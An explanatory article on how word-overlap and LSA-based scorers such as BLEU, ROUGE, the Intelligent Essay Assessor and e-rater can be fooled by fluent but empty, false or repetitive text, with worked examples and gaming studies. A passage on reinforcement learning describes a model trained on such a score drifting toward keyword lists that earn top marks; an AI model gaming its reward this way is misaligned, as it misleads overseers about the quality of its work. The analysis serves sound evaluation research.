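# How well cheap automatic text scorers withstand fluent but empty writing

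## How a score is computed from words alone

Automatic text scoring means using a computer program to give a piece of writing a numerical score. Testing companies use it to mark essays, teachers use it for short exam answers, and researchers use it to compare systems that translate, summarise or answer questions. Developers of language models also use the scores during training. The main attraction is speed, since a program that counts words needs only seconds. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, put even a simple manual evaluation for the Document Understanding Conference, a large evaluation of summarising systems, at more than 3,000 hours of human work.

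A cheap scorer is a program that rates a text from its word counts, its word overlap with another text, fixed vectors for its words or sentences, or surface features such as length, without running the text through a large language model. Most cheap scorers need a reference, which is an example of a good answer, such as a textbook passage, a graded essay or an expert's summary. The best-known scorers are more than twenty years old and still common. In their literature review *Text Generation*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) counted 69 papers from 2017 to 2023 that proposed, surveyed or applied the overlap score BLEU, and 46 for the related score ROUGE. They also warn that both scores are sometimes high for poor texts, and that researchers keep using them because they cost so little.

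These scorers compute a score from a text's word choice, which usually reflects its meaning. But a text can contain the expected words without the meaning, so writing that is fluent and on topic may score well even if it gives the reader no answer. The arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand.

### From words to vectors

A bag of words records how often each word occurs in a text and ignores word order. The Stanford NLP Group's *Term frequency and weighting* calls it a "quantitative digest" of the document. York University's *Vector Space Model* gives the example of "John is quicker than Mary" and "Mary is quicker than John", which have the same bag. Giving each word in the vocabulary its own axis turns the bag into a vector, a long list of numbers that are mostly zero.

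Raw counts give "the" far too much influence. The standard remedy comes from document search, where a program matches the words of a request against the words of stored documents. Spärck Jones (1972), in *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*, proposed that a match on a rare word should count for more than a match on a common one. Under her scheme, in a collection of 200 documents, a word with 90 occurrences had weight 2 and a word with three had weight 7. A document that shared two fairly common words with the request scored 8, and one that shared two rare words scored 13, whereas plain counting would have scored them equally. When she deleted the very frequent words altogether, the search got worse, because requests contain many frequent words. In one collection, the maximum recall (the share of relevant documents that the search found) fell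 from 75 to 25 per cent.

The form in use today replaces her stepped weights with a logarithm:

```
idf(word) = log( documents in the collection / documents containing the word )
tf-idf    = (weight for how often the word occurs in this text) × idf(word)
```

Westmont College teaches the idf formula using an example collection of a million documents. "Calpurnia" occurs in one of them and has an idf of 6 (the logarithm is to base 10), "animal" occurs in ten and has 5, and "the" occurs in all of them and has 0. Robertson (2004) describes the idf weight as extremely widely used since 1972, and finds a good theoretical justification for it within the probability theory of document search. That justification doesn't automatically carry over to grading, because finding the right document in a collection is a different task from judging whether a document is good. Spärck Jones said that her weights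 emphasise a word's value for telling documents apart over its value as a sign of what a document contains.

To compare two vectors, most scorers take the cosine of the angle between them:

```
cosine(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / ( √Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ² )
```

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when the texts have no weighted word in common. Because the formula divides by the lengths of the vectors, a text repeated twice scores the same as a single copy. Latent semantic analysis, which some essay graders use, takes the same cosine after compressing the word counts into a few hundred dimensions.

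An embedding is a vector that a neural network computes for a word, a sentence or a whole text. Training places expressions with similar uses close together, so the cosine of two embeddings can be high even when the texts share no words. BERTScore, for example, uses this to match each word of a text to the most similar word in the reference.

### An honest answer and an empty one

Suppose an exam asks how blood gets from the heart to the rest of the body. The reference is "The heart pumps oxygenated blood through arteries to the body." One student writes "Blood leaves the heart in arteries", which is thin but correct. Another writes "The heart and the blood and the arteries and the body are important", which answers nothing. Many scorers begin by removing common words such as "the", "and" and "in", which leaves:

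- Reference: heart, pumps, oxygenated, blood, arteries, body (6 words)
- Honest answer: blood, leaves, heart, arteries (4 words, 3 of them in the reference)
- Empty answer: heart, blood, arteries, body, important (5 words, 4 of them in the reference)

Each word occurs once, so every entry in the three vectors is 1 or 0. The numerator of the cosine is therefore the number of shared words, and the length of each vector is the square root of its number of words. The same counts are enough to compute recall, the share of the reference's words that the answer contains, and precision, the share of the answer's words that the reference contains.

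| | Honest answer | Empty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 3 / (√6 × √4) = 0.61 | 4 / (√6 × √5) = 0.73 |
| Recall | 3/6 = 0.50 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Precision | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

The empty answer scores higher on all three. Its extra match is "body", a word the student could have copied from the question. The honest answer loses precision because of "leaves", the verb it needs to answer the question.

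Giving rare words more weight doesn't help here. Neither student used "pumps" or "oxygenated", the words likely to have the highest weights. The empty answer contains every reference word that the honest one does, plus "body". Each answer also has one word that the reference lacks, "important" in the empty answer and "leaves" in the honest one. The empty answer still has the higher cosine, whatever the other weights are, as long as "important" is no rarer than "leaves" in the background collection.

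The decision to remove common words does matter. With them left in, and with "the" credited only as often as the reference has it, the honest answer has a precision of 4/6 and the empty one 6/13. Recall still favours the empty answer, 6/10 against 4/10. A preparatory step that looks like housekeeping has reversed one verdict out of two. (The example is contrived, and it can't tell anyone how often this happens with real students.)

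### BLEU and ROUGE

Both scores extend precision and recall from single words to n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. "The heart pumps" contains two 2-grams, "the heart" and "heart pumps". Longer runs keep some of the word order that the bag of words discards.

A group at IBM designed BLEU for machine translation, on the principle that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) explain how it works in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*. For each n from 1 to 4, the program counts the n-grams in the candidate translation that also occur in the references. It clips each n-gram's count to the highest number of times that n-gram occurs in any single reference. The heart sentence contains "blood" once, so clipping reduces the word precision of the "translation" "blood blood blood blood" from 1 to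 1/4. For each n, the program then adds up the clipped counts over the whole test set and divides by the number of n-grams in the candidates, which gives four precisions, p₁ to p₄.

Precision alone would still favour very short texts, since the single word "blood" has a precision of 1. The usual counterweight is recall, but BLEU allows several references for each sentence, and these may render the same word in different ways. A good translation uses one of the renderings, and a translation that recalled them all would be a bad one. So BLEU checks length instead:

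```
BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1              if c > r
BP = e^(1 − r/c)    if c ≤ r
```

Here c is the total length of the candidate translations, and r is the total length of the references, using the reference closest in length to each candidate sentence. BP is the brevity penalty. A short companion paper, *Machine Translation Evaluation* (Papineni, 2002), says it "acts like a cheating detector". So BLEU's designers considered gaming, and they guarded against repetition and extreme brevity. Papineni also points out that a sentence with no words in common with the references scores 0 however fluent it is, because BLEU gives credit only for words that match a reference.

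In the heart example, the penalty puts the empty answer ahead of the honest one. Neither answer shares a run of three words with the reference, so the standard formula gives both a 0, but a version that stops at 2-grams separates them. With all words left in, the honest answer has 1-gram and 2-gram precisions of 4/6 and 1/5, whose geometric mean is 0.37. The empty answer has 6/13 and 2/12, with a mean of 0.28. The honest answer has six words against the reference's ten, so the penalty multiplies its score by 0.51, which lowers it to 0.19. The empty answer has thirteen words, so its score stays at 0.28.

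ROUGE, which Lin introduced for summaries, starts from recall:

```
ROUGE-N = n-grams shared by candidate and references / n-grams in the references
```

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, or LCS: the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of m words and a candidate of n words,

```
R = LCS/m      P = LCS/n      ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P)
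```

and β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. Lin illustrates the difference with the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one 2-gram with it, "the gunman", so ROUGE-2 can't separate them. ROUGE-L with β = 1 gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5. That is an improvement, although a sentence that reports the wrong death still collects half the marks.

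For the Document Understanding Conference, β was so large that only recall counted. Under pure recall, adding words never lowers the score, and a text that keeps growing will eventually pick up more matches. This had little effect at the conference because the summaries compared were of roughly equal length, for example about 100 words. Since it matters a good deal in other settings, Becker and colleagues note that researchers now often report ROUGE-F1, which balances recall and precision and so penalises padding.

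### Kinds of bad text

These formulas treat different kinds of bad text quite differently. Content-free text gives the reader no answer to the task, however fluent or relevant it sounds. False text gives a wrong answer. Scrambled text has suitable words in an order that makes no sense. Off-topic text is about something else, though the writing may be excellent. The table shows scores for one example of each against the heart sentence, again without the common words. The last two columns are ROUGE-2 and the recall part of ROUGE-L.

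| Answer | Cosine | Word recall | 2-gram recall | LCS recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: "Blood leaves the heart in arteries" | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Content-free: "The heart and the blood and the arteries and the body are important" | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| False: "The body pumps oxygenated blood through arteries to the heart" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Scrambled: the reference backwards | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
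| Off-topic: "Plants turn sunlight into sugar" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The off-topic answer scores low on every measure. The scrambled answer gets full marks on the two measures that ignore word order and almost none on the two that use it. The content-free and false answers score higher than the honest one on every measure. Using word order widens the gap, because the content-free answer happens to list its nouns in the same order as the reference, while the honest student put the blood before the heart.

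A scorer can thus pass a test with one kind of bad text and fail with another. If shuffling the words of good essays makes their scores collapse, that shows only that the scorer penalizes scrambled text, not that it detects nonsense in general. Adding a grammar check would also help against scrambled text, but it wouldn't catch empty answers, because their grammar is fine.

*Towards Neural Similarity Evaluators* (Kané, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar split between score and meaning for BLEU and ROUGE. Adding a few negations to a reference reverses its meaning but leaves the score high. In their simplest versions, the scores can also stay very high when the words are rearranged into an unintelligible sentence. The paper also notes that a good paraphrase can score low because it uses different words, which makes it easier for an empty answer to outscore a good one.

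### Why agreement is not robustness

People usually justify a cheap scorer by its agreement with human raters on some set of texts. In an early test of BLEU, Papineni and colleagues took 50 Chinese sentences, each translated into English by three programs and two people, and had 20 judges rate the translations from 1 to 5. BLEU's scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of judges who spoke only English and 0.96 with those of bilingual judges (1 would be a perfect straight-line match). For Arabic, the correlation was 0.98.

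Some of that strength comes from the design. The French and Spanish comparisons in the same paper correlate average scores for whole systems, six for French and five for Spanish, and one "system" in each group was a human expert. A high correlation is easy to get with so few points and a professional translator at one end of the range. Correlations can be much lower for single sentences. Kané and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of how similar two sentences are, and found correlations of 0.31 for BLEU and 0.47 for ROUGE. Similarity of meaning isn't the same as quality of translation, so these results don't refute the earlier ones, but they do show that a correlation means little unless the reader knows what the raters judged and whether the scores were averages.

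A larger sample would not fix a deeper limitation, which is that the programs and people in the BLEU tests were all trying to translate. In texts written in good faith, length, vocabulary and quality tend to rise together. A student who understands circulation usually writes more, uses words like "oxygenated", and gets the facts right. In a class of such students, a scorer that measures only vocabulary will agree with a teacher who judges understanding. But a student who learns that vocabulary earns marks can supply it without the understanding, and the old agreement figure does not measure how accurately the scorer grades that student.

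Agreement is also an average, so rare failures barely affect it. If ten of a thousand essays are empty and a scorer gives all ten the top mark, its rate of agreement with the teachers drops by at most one percentage point. But anyone who knows how those ten were written can get the top mark at will.

A scorer's robustness depends on how high a worthless text can score, and measuring that requires a deliberate search for such texts. Mu (2022), in *Similarity between Units of Natural Language*, observes that researchers often try to debug similarity measures by fitting them more closely to human ratings. Mu instead built programs to attack the measures. The attacks produced strings that were not summaries but scored as well as the output of leading summarising systems, and sometimes better. Collecting more good-faith summaries would not have turned up these strings, because no one trying to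 summarise would write them.

None of this makes agreement worthless. If nobody is aiming at the score, agreement on good-faith texts is exactly the right thing to measure.

### How hard each use pushes on the score

How much the gap matters depends on how people use the score. When a scorer marks individual texts, such as exam essays, the writers may try to game it. Each writer submits a few texts and has to guess at the formula, though a tip like "write more and use the textbook's words" spreads easily among students. Each error is serious because a wrong mark affects one person and isn't averaged out across other texts.

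BLEU was made to rank systems. Papineni wanted developers to be able to check quality constantly and "weed out bad ideas from good ones". Averaging over hundreds of sentences cancels much of the random error in single scores, so a measure that is poor on one sentence can still put systems in a sensible order. Averaging does not remove a consistent bias, such as one towards longer output. When a team tries many versions of its system over months and keeps whichever scores highest, it also selects, even without intending to, for features that wrongly raise the score.

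A scorer is under the most pressure when it is used as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a program repeatedly has a model produce texts, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring texts become more likely. This continues for thousands of rounds or more. If random variation produces an empty phrase that scores well, training makes that phrase more frequent, even if no person has thought of the flaw. Under the bag-of-words cosine, the bare list "heart, pumps, oxygenated, blood, arteries, body" gets the maximum score of 1.00 on the exam question, the same as the reference, so the score would not push a model back towards writing a sentence.

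## The Intelligent Essay Assessor and essays with the meaning removed

A scorer that counts shared words is unfair to students who say the right thing in different words. Miller, in *Essay Assessment with Latent Semantic Analysis*, imagines a class writing about German shepherds. A student who always calls the dogs "Alsatians" loses marks if the reference essays never use that word. The problem is common. A study Miller cites found that two people choose the same word for a familiar thing less than 20 per cent of the time.

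Researchers in document search devised latent semantic analysis (LSA) to deal with this. In the late 1990s a group at the University of Colorado turned it into an essay grader. Knowledge Analysis Technologies, which Pearson Education later bought, sold the grader as the Intelligent Essay Assessor (IEA). Streeter, Psotka and colleagues, who worked for the company and the US armed forces, wrote in *The Credible Grading Machine* that the program "understands the meaning of written essays" and grades them as accurately as skilled people do. LSA does go beyond matching words, and its mathematics shows how far.

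### Placing words and essays in a space

Foltz, Landauer and colleagues, in *Methods for analysis and evaluation of the semantic content of a writing*, the patent on the grading method, start with a table. The program reads background texts on the subject, such as the course textbook, and gives each word a row and each document a column. A document can be a whole article, a paragraph or a single sentence. Each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in that document, and the program leaves out words that occur in only one. It then turns the counts into weights:

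```
weight  = log(count + 1) / entropy
entropy = −Σ p log p
```

Here p is the share of the word's occurrences that falls in a given document, and the sum runs over all documents. Entropy is high for a word spread evenly over many documents, so dividing by it has much the same effect as idf. A word that occurs once in each of two documents has a weight of 1 in both, while one that occurs once in each of a hundred has a weight of 0.15.

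Up to this point the method is a refined bag of words. What LSA adds is the singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra that writes the table Y as a product of three others:

```
Y = T S Dᵀ
```

T has a row of numbers for each word, and D has one for each document. S holds a scaling value for each dimension, in descending order. The program keeps the largest values, typically a few hundred, and sets the rest to zero. Multiplying the three tables together then gives the closest approximation of the original (in the least-squares sense) that so few dimensions allow. Because there are so few dimensions, words that occur in similar documents end up in similar positions, even if they never occur together.

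*How Well Can Passage Meaning be Derived without Using Word Order?* (Landauer, Laham and colleagues, 1997) illustrates the effect with nine titles of technical reports, five about people and computers and four about the mathematics of graphs. One of the computer titles concerns a "human machine interface" and another "user perceived response time". These two share no content word, and their columns in the raw table have a correlation of −0.33. After the table is reduced to two dimensions, the correlation is 0.85. A third title connects them because it contains "user", "computer" and "response time". The same reduction raises the average correlation across all five computer titles from 0.02 to 0.92.

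Nobody has a formula for the right number of dimensions. Using too many preserves chance differences in word choice, while real differences in subject are lost if there are too few. The patent recommends 100 or more for varied material.

A new essay has no column in the table, so the program works out a position d for it from its weighted word counts y:

```
d = yᵀ T S⁻¹
```

Apart from the scaling, d is the sum of the vectors of the essay's words. The patent also allows the average, which points in the same direction. Words that don't appear in the background texts have no vector, so they don't contribute to the sum. Since the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum, rearranging the essay's words doesn't change its position.

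### From a position to a grade

One of the content grade's two parts depends on the direction of the essay's vector. The program takes the cosine between the new essay and every human-graded essay, picks the ten most similar, and averages their grades, giving closer essays more weight. For example, if it used only three essays, with cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and grades of 4, 4 and 3, the result would be 3.7. Another version instead takes the cosine with a single reference, such as a textbook section. Either way, an essay scores well because its vocabulary resembles that of highly graded essays or the reference text.

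The other part is meant to capture how much the student knows. Foltz and his co-inventors compute it as the length of the essay's vector (the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates) and interpret it as "the number of important ideas represented in the ungraded essay". A small example shows the problem. Suppose that in a two-dimensional space the reference lies at (4, 3), and the word vectors of a five-word essay add up to (3, 4). The student then pastes in the same essay again.

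| | Essay once | Essay pasted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the word vectors | (3, 4) | (6, 8) |
| Cosine with the reference | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Length of the sum | 5 | 10 |
| Length of the average | 1 | 1 |

If the program adds up the word vectors, the second copy doubles the "important ideas" without any loss of similarity. If it averages them, pasting gains nothing. (If it also applies the logarithm to the essay's own counts, the gain is smaller. Going from one use of a word to two multiplies its weight by 1.58, and the cosine may shift slightly because frequent words gain less than rare ones.)

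Averaging also has a weakness, because words with very short vectors, such as most connecting words, pull the average towards zero. A student could therefore lengthen the average vector by deleting those words and leaving a list of technical terms. Chali and Hasan, who built their own LSA grader, warn in *Automatically Assessing Free Texts* (2012) that a handful of highly typical terms can earn a good grade and that repeating important terms can inflate one.

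The patent allows either the sum or the average. Landauer and colleagues used the average in their published experiments, so pasting would have failed there. They also checked whether vector length merely reflected word count. In their essays on the heart, vector length correlated at 0.65 with the readers' grades, while word count correlated at 0.03. This fairly answers the charge that the program merely rewards long essays. But the students had been told to write about 250 words, so the essays probably didn't vary much in length, and none of the students had a reason to pad.

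### How well it agreed with readers

In the heart experiment, 94 undergraduates wrote about the anatomy, function and purpose of the heart. Two professional readers from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation, graded each essay from 1 to 5 for how much correct knowledge it conveyed. LSA's space was built from 27 encyclopedia articles. The second experiment used 273 essays by psychology students on three topics, and its space was built from the course textbook. The table gives the correlations when the program graded each essay by the ten essays nearest to it.

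| Topic | Essays | Between the two readers | LSA with the readers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 94 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Attachment in children | 55 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Aphasia | 109 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Operant conditioning | 109 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| All psychology essays | 273 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

The comparison slightly favors LSA, because an average of two readers has less random error than a single reader's grades and is easier to predict. LSA scored 0.68 and 0.77 against the individual readers of the heart essays. One of the figures in the attachment row looks like a fluke, since a program can hardly predict grades that are mostly random error.

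A better argument for the method comes from a separate short-answer test that the heart students took. The readers' average grade correlated 0.70 with the test scores, and the LSA grade correlated 0.81. LSA reached 0.77 even without any graded essays, using only a textbook section as the reference. So on these essays the program measured something that went with knowing about the heart, rather than just imitating the readers' habits.

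Miller's review gives even higher correlations with human graders for later versions of the commercial program, at 0.83 for content and up to 0.90 for the overall grade, against 0.68 for style and 0.66 for mechanics (such as spelling and grammar). Other groups that built their own LSA graders had less success. Chali and Hasan set grade thresholds on 61 essays from an occupational therapy course and tested on the remaining 30. Their correlations ran from 0.32 to 0.68 depending on the weighting formula, and the best result came from a combination of logarithm and entropy like the one in the patent. Wild, Stahl and colleagues, in *Parameters Driving Effectiveness of Automated Essay Scoring with LSA*, tried 2,016 combinations of settings on 43 German answers to a marketing question, and even the best weighting scheme averaged only 0.36. This suggests that LSA needs careful tuning and fairly long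 texts to do as well as its developers reported. It doesn't contradict the heart experiment, because the German answers had only about 56 words each, which gives LSA little text to compare.

Landauer and colleagues, who developed the Intelligent Essay Assessor, knew that LSA ignores word order. They give two sentences made of the same words, one about an office worker with a drinking problem and one about an office manager who hits a sales worker with a bottle. LSA treats them as identical. They respond that such pairs prove only that a method without word order will sometimes be wrong, and are almost no evidence of how much order contributes to ordinary prose. They argue that it is very hard to write several correct sentences on a complex subject using words that could equally well express something quite different. They add that readers may reject scrambled sentences out of habit, even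 where the order contributed little to the meaning.

This argument is reasonable for texts people write when they are trying to explain something, but the next experiments used texts that nobody would write for that purpose.

### McGee's three altered essays

In *Taking a Spin on the Intelligent Essay Assessor*, McGee describes testing the program in 2001, when he was running a college writing programme. The company's website had a public demonstration with sample essays on five topics, four from the developers' own experiments and a fifth on the Great Depression. The company promised on the site that the program measured "factual knowledge based on semantic content" and was free of superficial factors such as word counts. McGee altered a high-scoring sample from each of three topics and resubmitted it to see which features the score depended on.

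The first was an essay on the heart that had scored 4 out of 5 overall, with 4 for content and 3 each for style and mechanics. It described the blood's path around the body in order. McGee reversed the order of its thirteen sentences without changing their wording, so it began with the end of the cycle and finished with the definition of the heart. All the scores stayed the same.

Reversing the essay could not change its content score, because the same words give the same vector, the same ten neighbours and the same length. For the style score, the patent does include a measure of coherence, the cosine between each sentence and the next. But reversing an essay keeps the same sentences next to each other, and the cosine of A with B equals the cosine of B with A, so the twelve cosines are the same, in reverse order. McGee concluded that neither coherence nor overall arrangement affected how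 the program measured meaning. His result fits that conclusion, but it fits equally well with a program that measures coherence between neighbouring sentences regardless of which comes first. Shuffling the sentences at random would have distinguished between these two explanations.

For the second test, McGee chose the history essay, the longest sample at 564 words, which had scored 5 overall, 5 for content and 4 each for style and mechanics. He inverted the facts in all 24 sentences, changing "was" to "was not", "biggest" to "smallest" and "before" to "after". In the altered version, the stock market crashed in 1938, nine years after the events it had caused in the original, and Roosevelt set out to end foreign markets for American goods. The altered essay received the same scores as the original.

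Here the words did change, so the vector may not be identical, but a large change is unlikely. Swapping the two dates leaves the word counts the same. "Not" occurs in so many documents that it has almost no weight, if the program counts it at all. Writers on trade use both "expand" and "diminish", so these opposites occur in similar documents, and LSA tends to give such words similar vectors. The same tendency helps it recognise synonyms. Landauer and colleagues report that LSA did as well on a standard English synonym test as successful foreign applicants to American colleges.

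In the two-dimensional example above, suppose one word of the essay has the vector (0.3, 0.5) and its opposite has (0.4, 0.4). Replacing the word with its opposite moves the essay from (3, 4) to (3.1, 3.9) and raises its cosine with the reference from 0.96 to 0.97, so the false version scores slightly higher. With other numbers it could score slightly lower, because the direction of the shift doesn't depend on which statement is true. On a scale of whole marks from 1 to 5, rounding usually removes shifts of this size.

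By the third test, McGee wanted to know whether the program would reject any text. The question described a stroke patient and asked which symptoms would point to damage in each of three areas of the brain. The sample answer had scored 7 out of 10 overall, with 7 for content, 7 for style and 6 for mechanics. McGee kept much of its vocabulary but turned the diagnosis into nonsense and garbled the syntax in several places. In the new version, the student proposes to "alert Tom Broca that his communicate was damaged" and to fasten the patient's angular gyrus to his occipital lobe.

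The content score fell from 7 to 6. Scrambling alone can't affect an LSA content score, so the lost point must have come from the changes of wording. McGee had replaced "temporal" with "temporarily", for instance, and "left hemisphere" with "far left wing". Terms like "temporal" and "hemisphere" probably counted heavily in this answer. The mechanics score rose from 6 to 7, and the overall score stayed at 7. Separate statistical measures, not LSA, produce the mechanics score, and McGee found no explanation for the rise. Whatever those measures were, they didn't penalise a sentence like the one about Tom Broca.

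Four years later McGee submitted the three altered essays again, and their scores had not changed.

### What three essays can't settle

McGee's experiments are too limited to support his conclusion that LSA is "wildly unsuited to the scoring of student essays". He altered one essay in each of three ways, which shows that such failures exist but not how often they would affect real grades. He used a free demonstration, and a school or testing company might have used other settings and human readers as well. He reports scores and mentions no warnings, so it isn't clear whether the demonstration included the "extensive validity self-checks" that the website advertised.

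All three texts also began as good answers, and most of their words were on topic. A student who knows nothing about aphasia can't easily produce terms like "Wernicke's area" and "angular gyrus", which McGee already had in front of him. The program gave much of its credit for vocabulary that the original student had learned.

McGee also did not submit a strictly content-free essay. The history essay was false, the heart essay was out of order, and the aphasia answer was partly ungrammatical. Since LSA does not represent what a sentence asserts, a smooth but empty essay with the right vocabulary should score well too. This prediction comes from the mathematics of LSA, and McGee's scores make it more plausible but do not test it.

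### Good faith and unusual essays

Defenders of automatic grading object that a fair test should use the kind of essay that real students submit, written in good faith. McGee attributes this argument to ETS, which makes the rival grader e-rater, rather than to the developers of IEA. ETS staff admitted that people can design essays to trick a grader into giving top marks. Their own researchers did so and used the results to improve the program.

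This is a strong reply to the aphasia essay, because no student would hand in an essay like that. It works less well for the history essay, because McGee's inverted facts exaggerate an error that students make in good faith. Miller points out that a student might confuse "left" and "right" throughout an essay on the ventricles of the heart. LSA would miss this serious mistake entirely.

Students can also stop writing in good faith once they see their score. Miller describes State the Essence, an LSA program that helped schoolchildren write summaries. It gave them a number for how well they had covered the source text and let them revise as often as they liked. Many stopped caring about good writing and raised the number in the easiest way they could find. They were not seriously cheating, since the program's design encouraged this, but human graders marked their summaries down heavily for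 organisation and mechanics. The developers then replaced the number with bars for each section of the source, which improved the way students used the program.

IEA's developers answered with checks. According to Miller, the program had components that flagged papers that were nonsensical, copied from other essays, "conspicuously seeded with buzzwords" or otherwise unusual. Foltz, Rosenstein and Lochbaum (2013), in *Improving performance of automated scoring through detection of outliers*, explain the reasoning behind such checks, using 559 essays on one topic. (They caution that IEA doesn't use every feature they discuss.) A scoring formula is reliable only for essays like those it learned from. Human grades stop rising once sentences average about 25 words, for example, but a straight-line formula goes on adding credit. They also note that overall length is easy to pad in "bad-faith attempts".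 So the program should measure how far a new essay lies from the training essays, and pass distant ones to a human reader. One suitable measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

```
distance² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)
```

Here x is the list of the essay's feature values, μ is the average list in the training essays, and Σ describes how the features vary together. Σ lets the program detect odd combinations, such as a long essay with a very small vocabulary, even when each value is typical on its own. Many of the features take extreme values more often than a normal distribution would predict, so a strict cut-off causes false alarms, sending people many essays that the program could have graded correctly.

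Checks of this kind would probably catch the cruder tricks. An essay pasted twice is unusually long and repetitive. The garbled aphasia answer would have unusual values on any feature based on runs of words, and the 2013 paper includes such features. In a more recent Pearson paper, *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*, Hughes and Clesham (2024) also treat gaming as a reason to combine automatic scoring with human judgement.

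The distance measures how unusual an essay is, and a false or empty essay needn't be unusual. McGee's history essay had an ordinary length, ordinary sentences and nearly the same vocabulary as a top-scoring answer. On features like these it would lie close to the best training essays, so the distance would not lead the program to send it to a person.

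## E-rater and the Babel generator's nonsense essays

E-rater, the ETS rival to the Intelligent Essay Assessor, mostly measures an essay's grammar, organisation and word difficulty. In 2008 ETS began using it on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for admission to graduate school, and schools can use it through a web service called Criterion. Both ETS and its critics have tried to get high marks from e-rater for bad essays, so the evidence of what happens when people write for the score is better here than in most cases.

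### From features to a mark

Developers of this kind of scorer typically start with a few hundred essays that people have already marked. As Attali and Burstein explain in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, developers pick the measurable features that best predict the marks and combine them in a statistical formula. The features stand in for what the examiner cares about. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, traces this idea to Ellis Page, who developed the first essay scorers in the 1960s. Computers at the time couldn't judge whether a word was apt, but they could count the uncommon words in an essay by checking it against a list of common ones, and students with good diction tend to use more uncommon words.

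Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, list the features that e-rater used in 2014 and 2016:

| Quality | What the program measures |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Errors of grammar, usage and mechanics |
| Organisation and development | Number of discourse elements, and their average length |
| Vocabulary | How rare the words are, and how long |
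| Idiom | Correct word combinations and prepositions |
| Style | Variety of sentences |
| Added by 2016 | Typical word sequences, transition cues and chains of related words, use of source material |

The program multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

```
score = constant + w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …
```

Linear regression chooses the weights that bring these scores as close as possible to the human marks.

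The table lists no feature called length, but organisation and development together measure it. Perelman equates discourse elements with paragraphs. An essay with 5 elements of 80 words each has 400 words. ETS's codes for the two features, LOGDTU and LOGDTA, suggest that the program takes logarithms, and log 5 + log 80 = log 400. If the two features had equal weights, doubling the number of paragraphs would therefore raise the score as much as doubling the length of each one. The vocabulary features also reward rare and long words whether or not they fit the sentence.

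E-rater can also use two topic-word features, which compare an essay's vocabulary with that of good and bad essays on the same question. Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani (2010), in *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring*, tested whether these helped. The GRE has an issue essay, in which the student takes a position on a statement, and an argument essay, in which the student assesses someone else's reasoning. On the issue essays, scores from a formula without topic words had a correlation of 0.79 with a human rater's scores, compared with 0.74 between two human raters. Adding topic words and fitting the formula to each question raised the correlation to 0.80. On the argument essays, the same changes raised it from 0.76 to 0.79, equal to the correlation between two human raters.

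ETS therefore adopted the general formula without topic words for the GRE. Attali and his co-authors concluded that the human raters hadn't given much importance to content. That conclusion goes further than their data, because topic words are a poor measure of content, and in good-faith essays a sound argument tends to come with length and correctness.

### ETS invites people to mislead its program

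Before using e-rater to score GRE essays, ETS asked people to try to fool it. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues recruited 27 writers, including students, linguistics professors and some of ETS's own assessment specialists. They told the writers how the program worked, including the cue words it looked for. They gave each writer two GRE questions and asked for two essays on each, one that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low. The writers produced 63 essays. Two trained readers, who didn't know what each writer was trying to do, marked them on the GRE's scale of 1 to 6, with 0 for essays that were off topic.

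The writers expected 30 essays to score too high, and 26 of them did. Six of the 26 scored only half a point above the readers' average, which might be chance. Twelve scored 1 to 1.5 points above it, five scored two to three points above, and three scored three or more points above. Lowering scores was harder, as only 10 of the 24 essays expected to score too low did so, none by more than two points.

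E-rater agreed poorly with the two human readers on these essays. The readers' marks correlated with each other at 0.82, so people had no special difficulty with the essays, but e-rater's marks correlated with theirs at only 0.42 and 0.37. The later version of e-rater in the topic-word study reached nearly double those correlations on ordinary GRE essays. Some of the gap may be due to improvements in the program, but the essays must account for much of it, since half of them were written so that the features e-rater measures would not match the quality of the writing.

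The writers who did best repeated the same paragraphs several times, or repeated one paragraph with a few key words changed and the sentences reordered. Others succeeded with faulty logic or rambling, as long as they used relevant words and complex sentences. Powers and colleagues say in a 2014 summary that later versions of e-rater flag repetitive essays and send them straight to human raters. This is a sensible way to handle repeated paragraphs, but it doesn't address faulty logic.

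According to FairTest's *Testing Computerized Writing Exams (expanded)*, a schoolboy in Virginia found the weakness on his own when he tried out his school's new ETS scorer with an eight-paragraph essay. Its opening paragraph repeated the sentence "I just wanted to see if this computer program worked." The program gave him a 4, its highest mark. FairTest campaigns against standardised tests and the boy's mother led a test reform group, so the account isn't neutral, but the family seems unlikely to have misread the mark.

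### Detecting essays that don't answer the question

ETS also needed to deal with students who ignored the question. In *Identifying off-topic student essays without topic-specific training data*, Higgins, Burstein and Attali (2006) describe the off-topic responses that students submitted to Criterion. Some students pasted in an essay on the wrong subject, copied out the question or typed random keys. Most often they wrote something coherent but irrelevant out of boredom or hostility, such as a polite letter to the computer explaining that the writer didn't have to take this part of the test.

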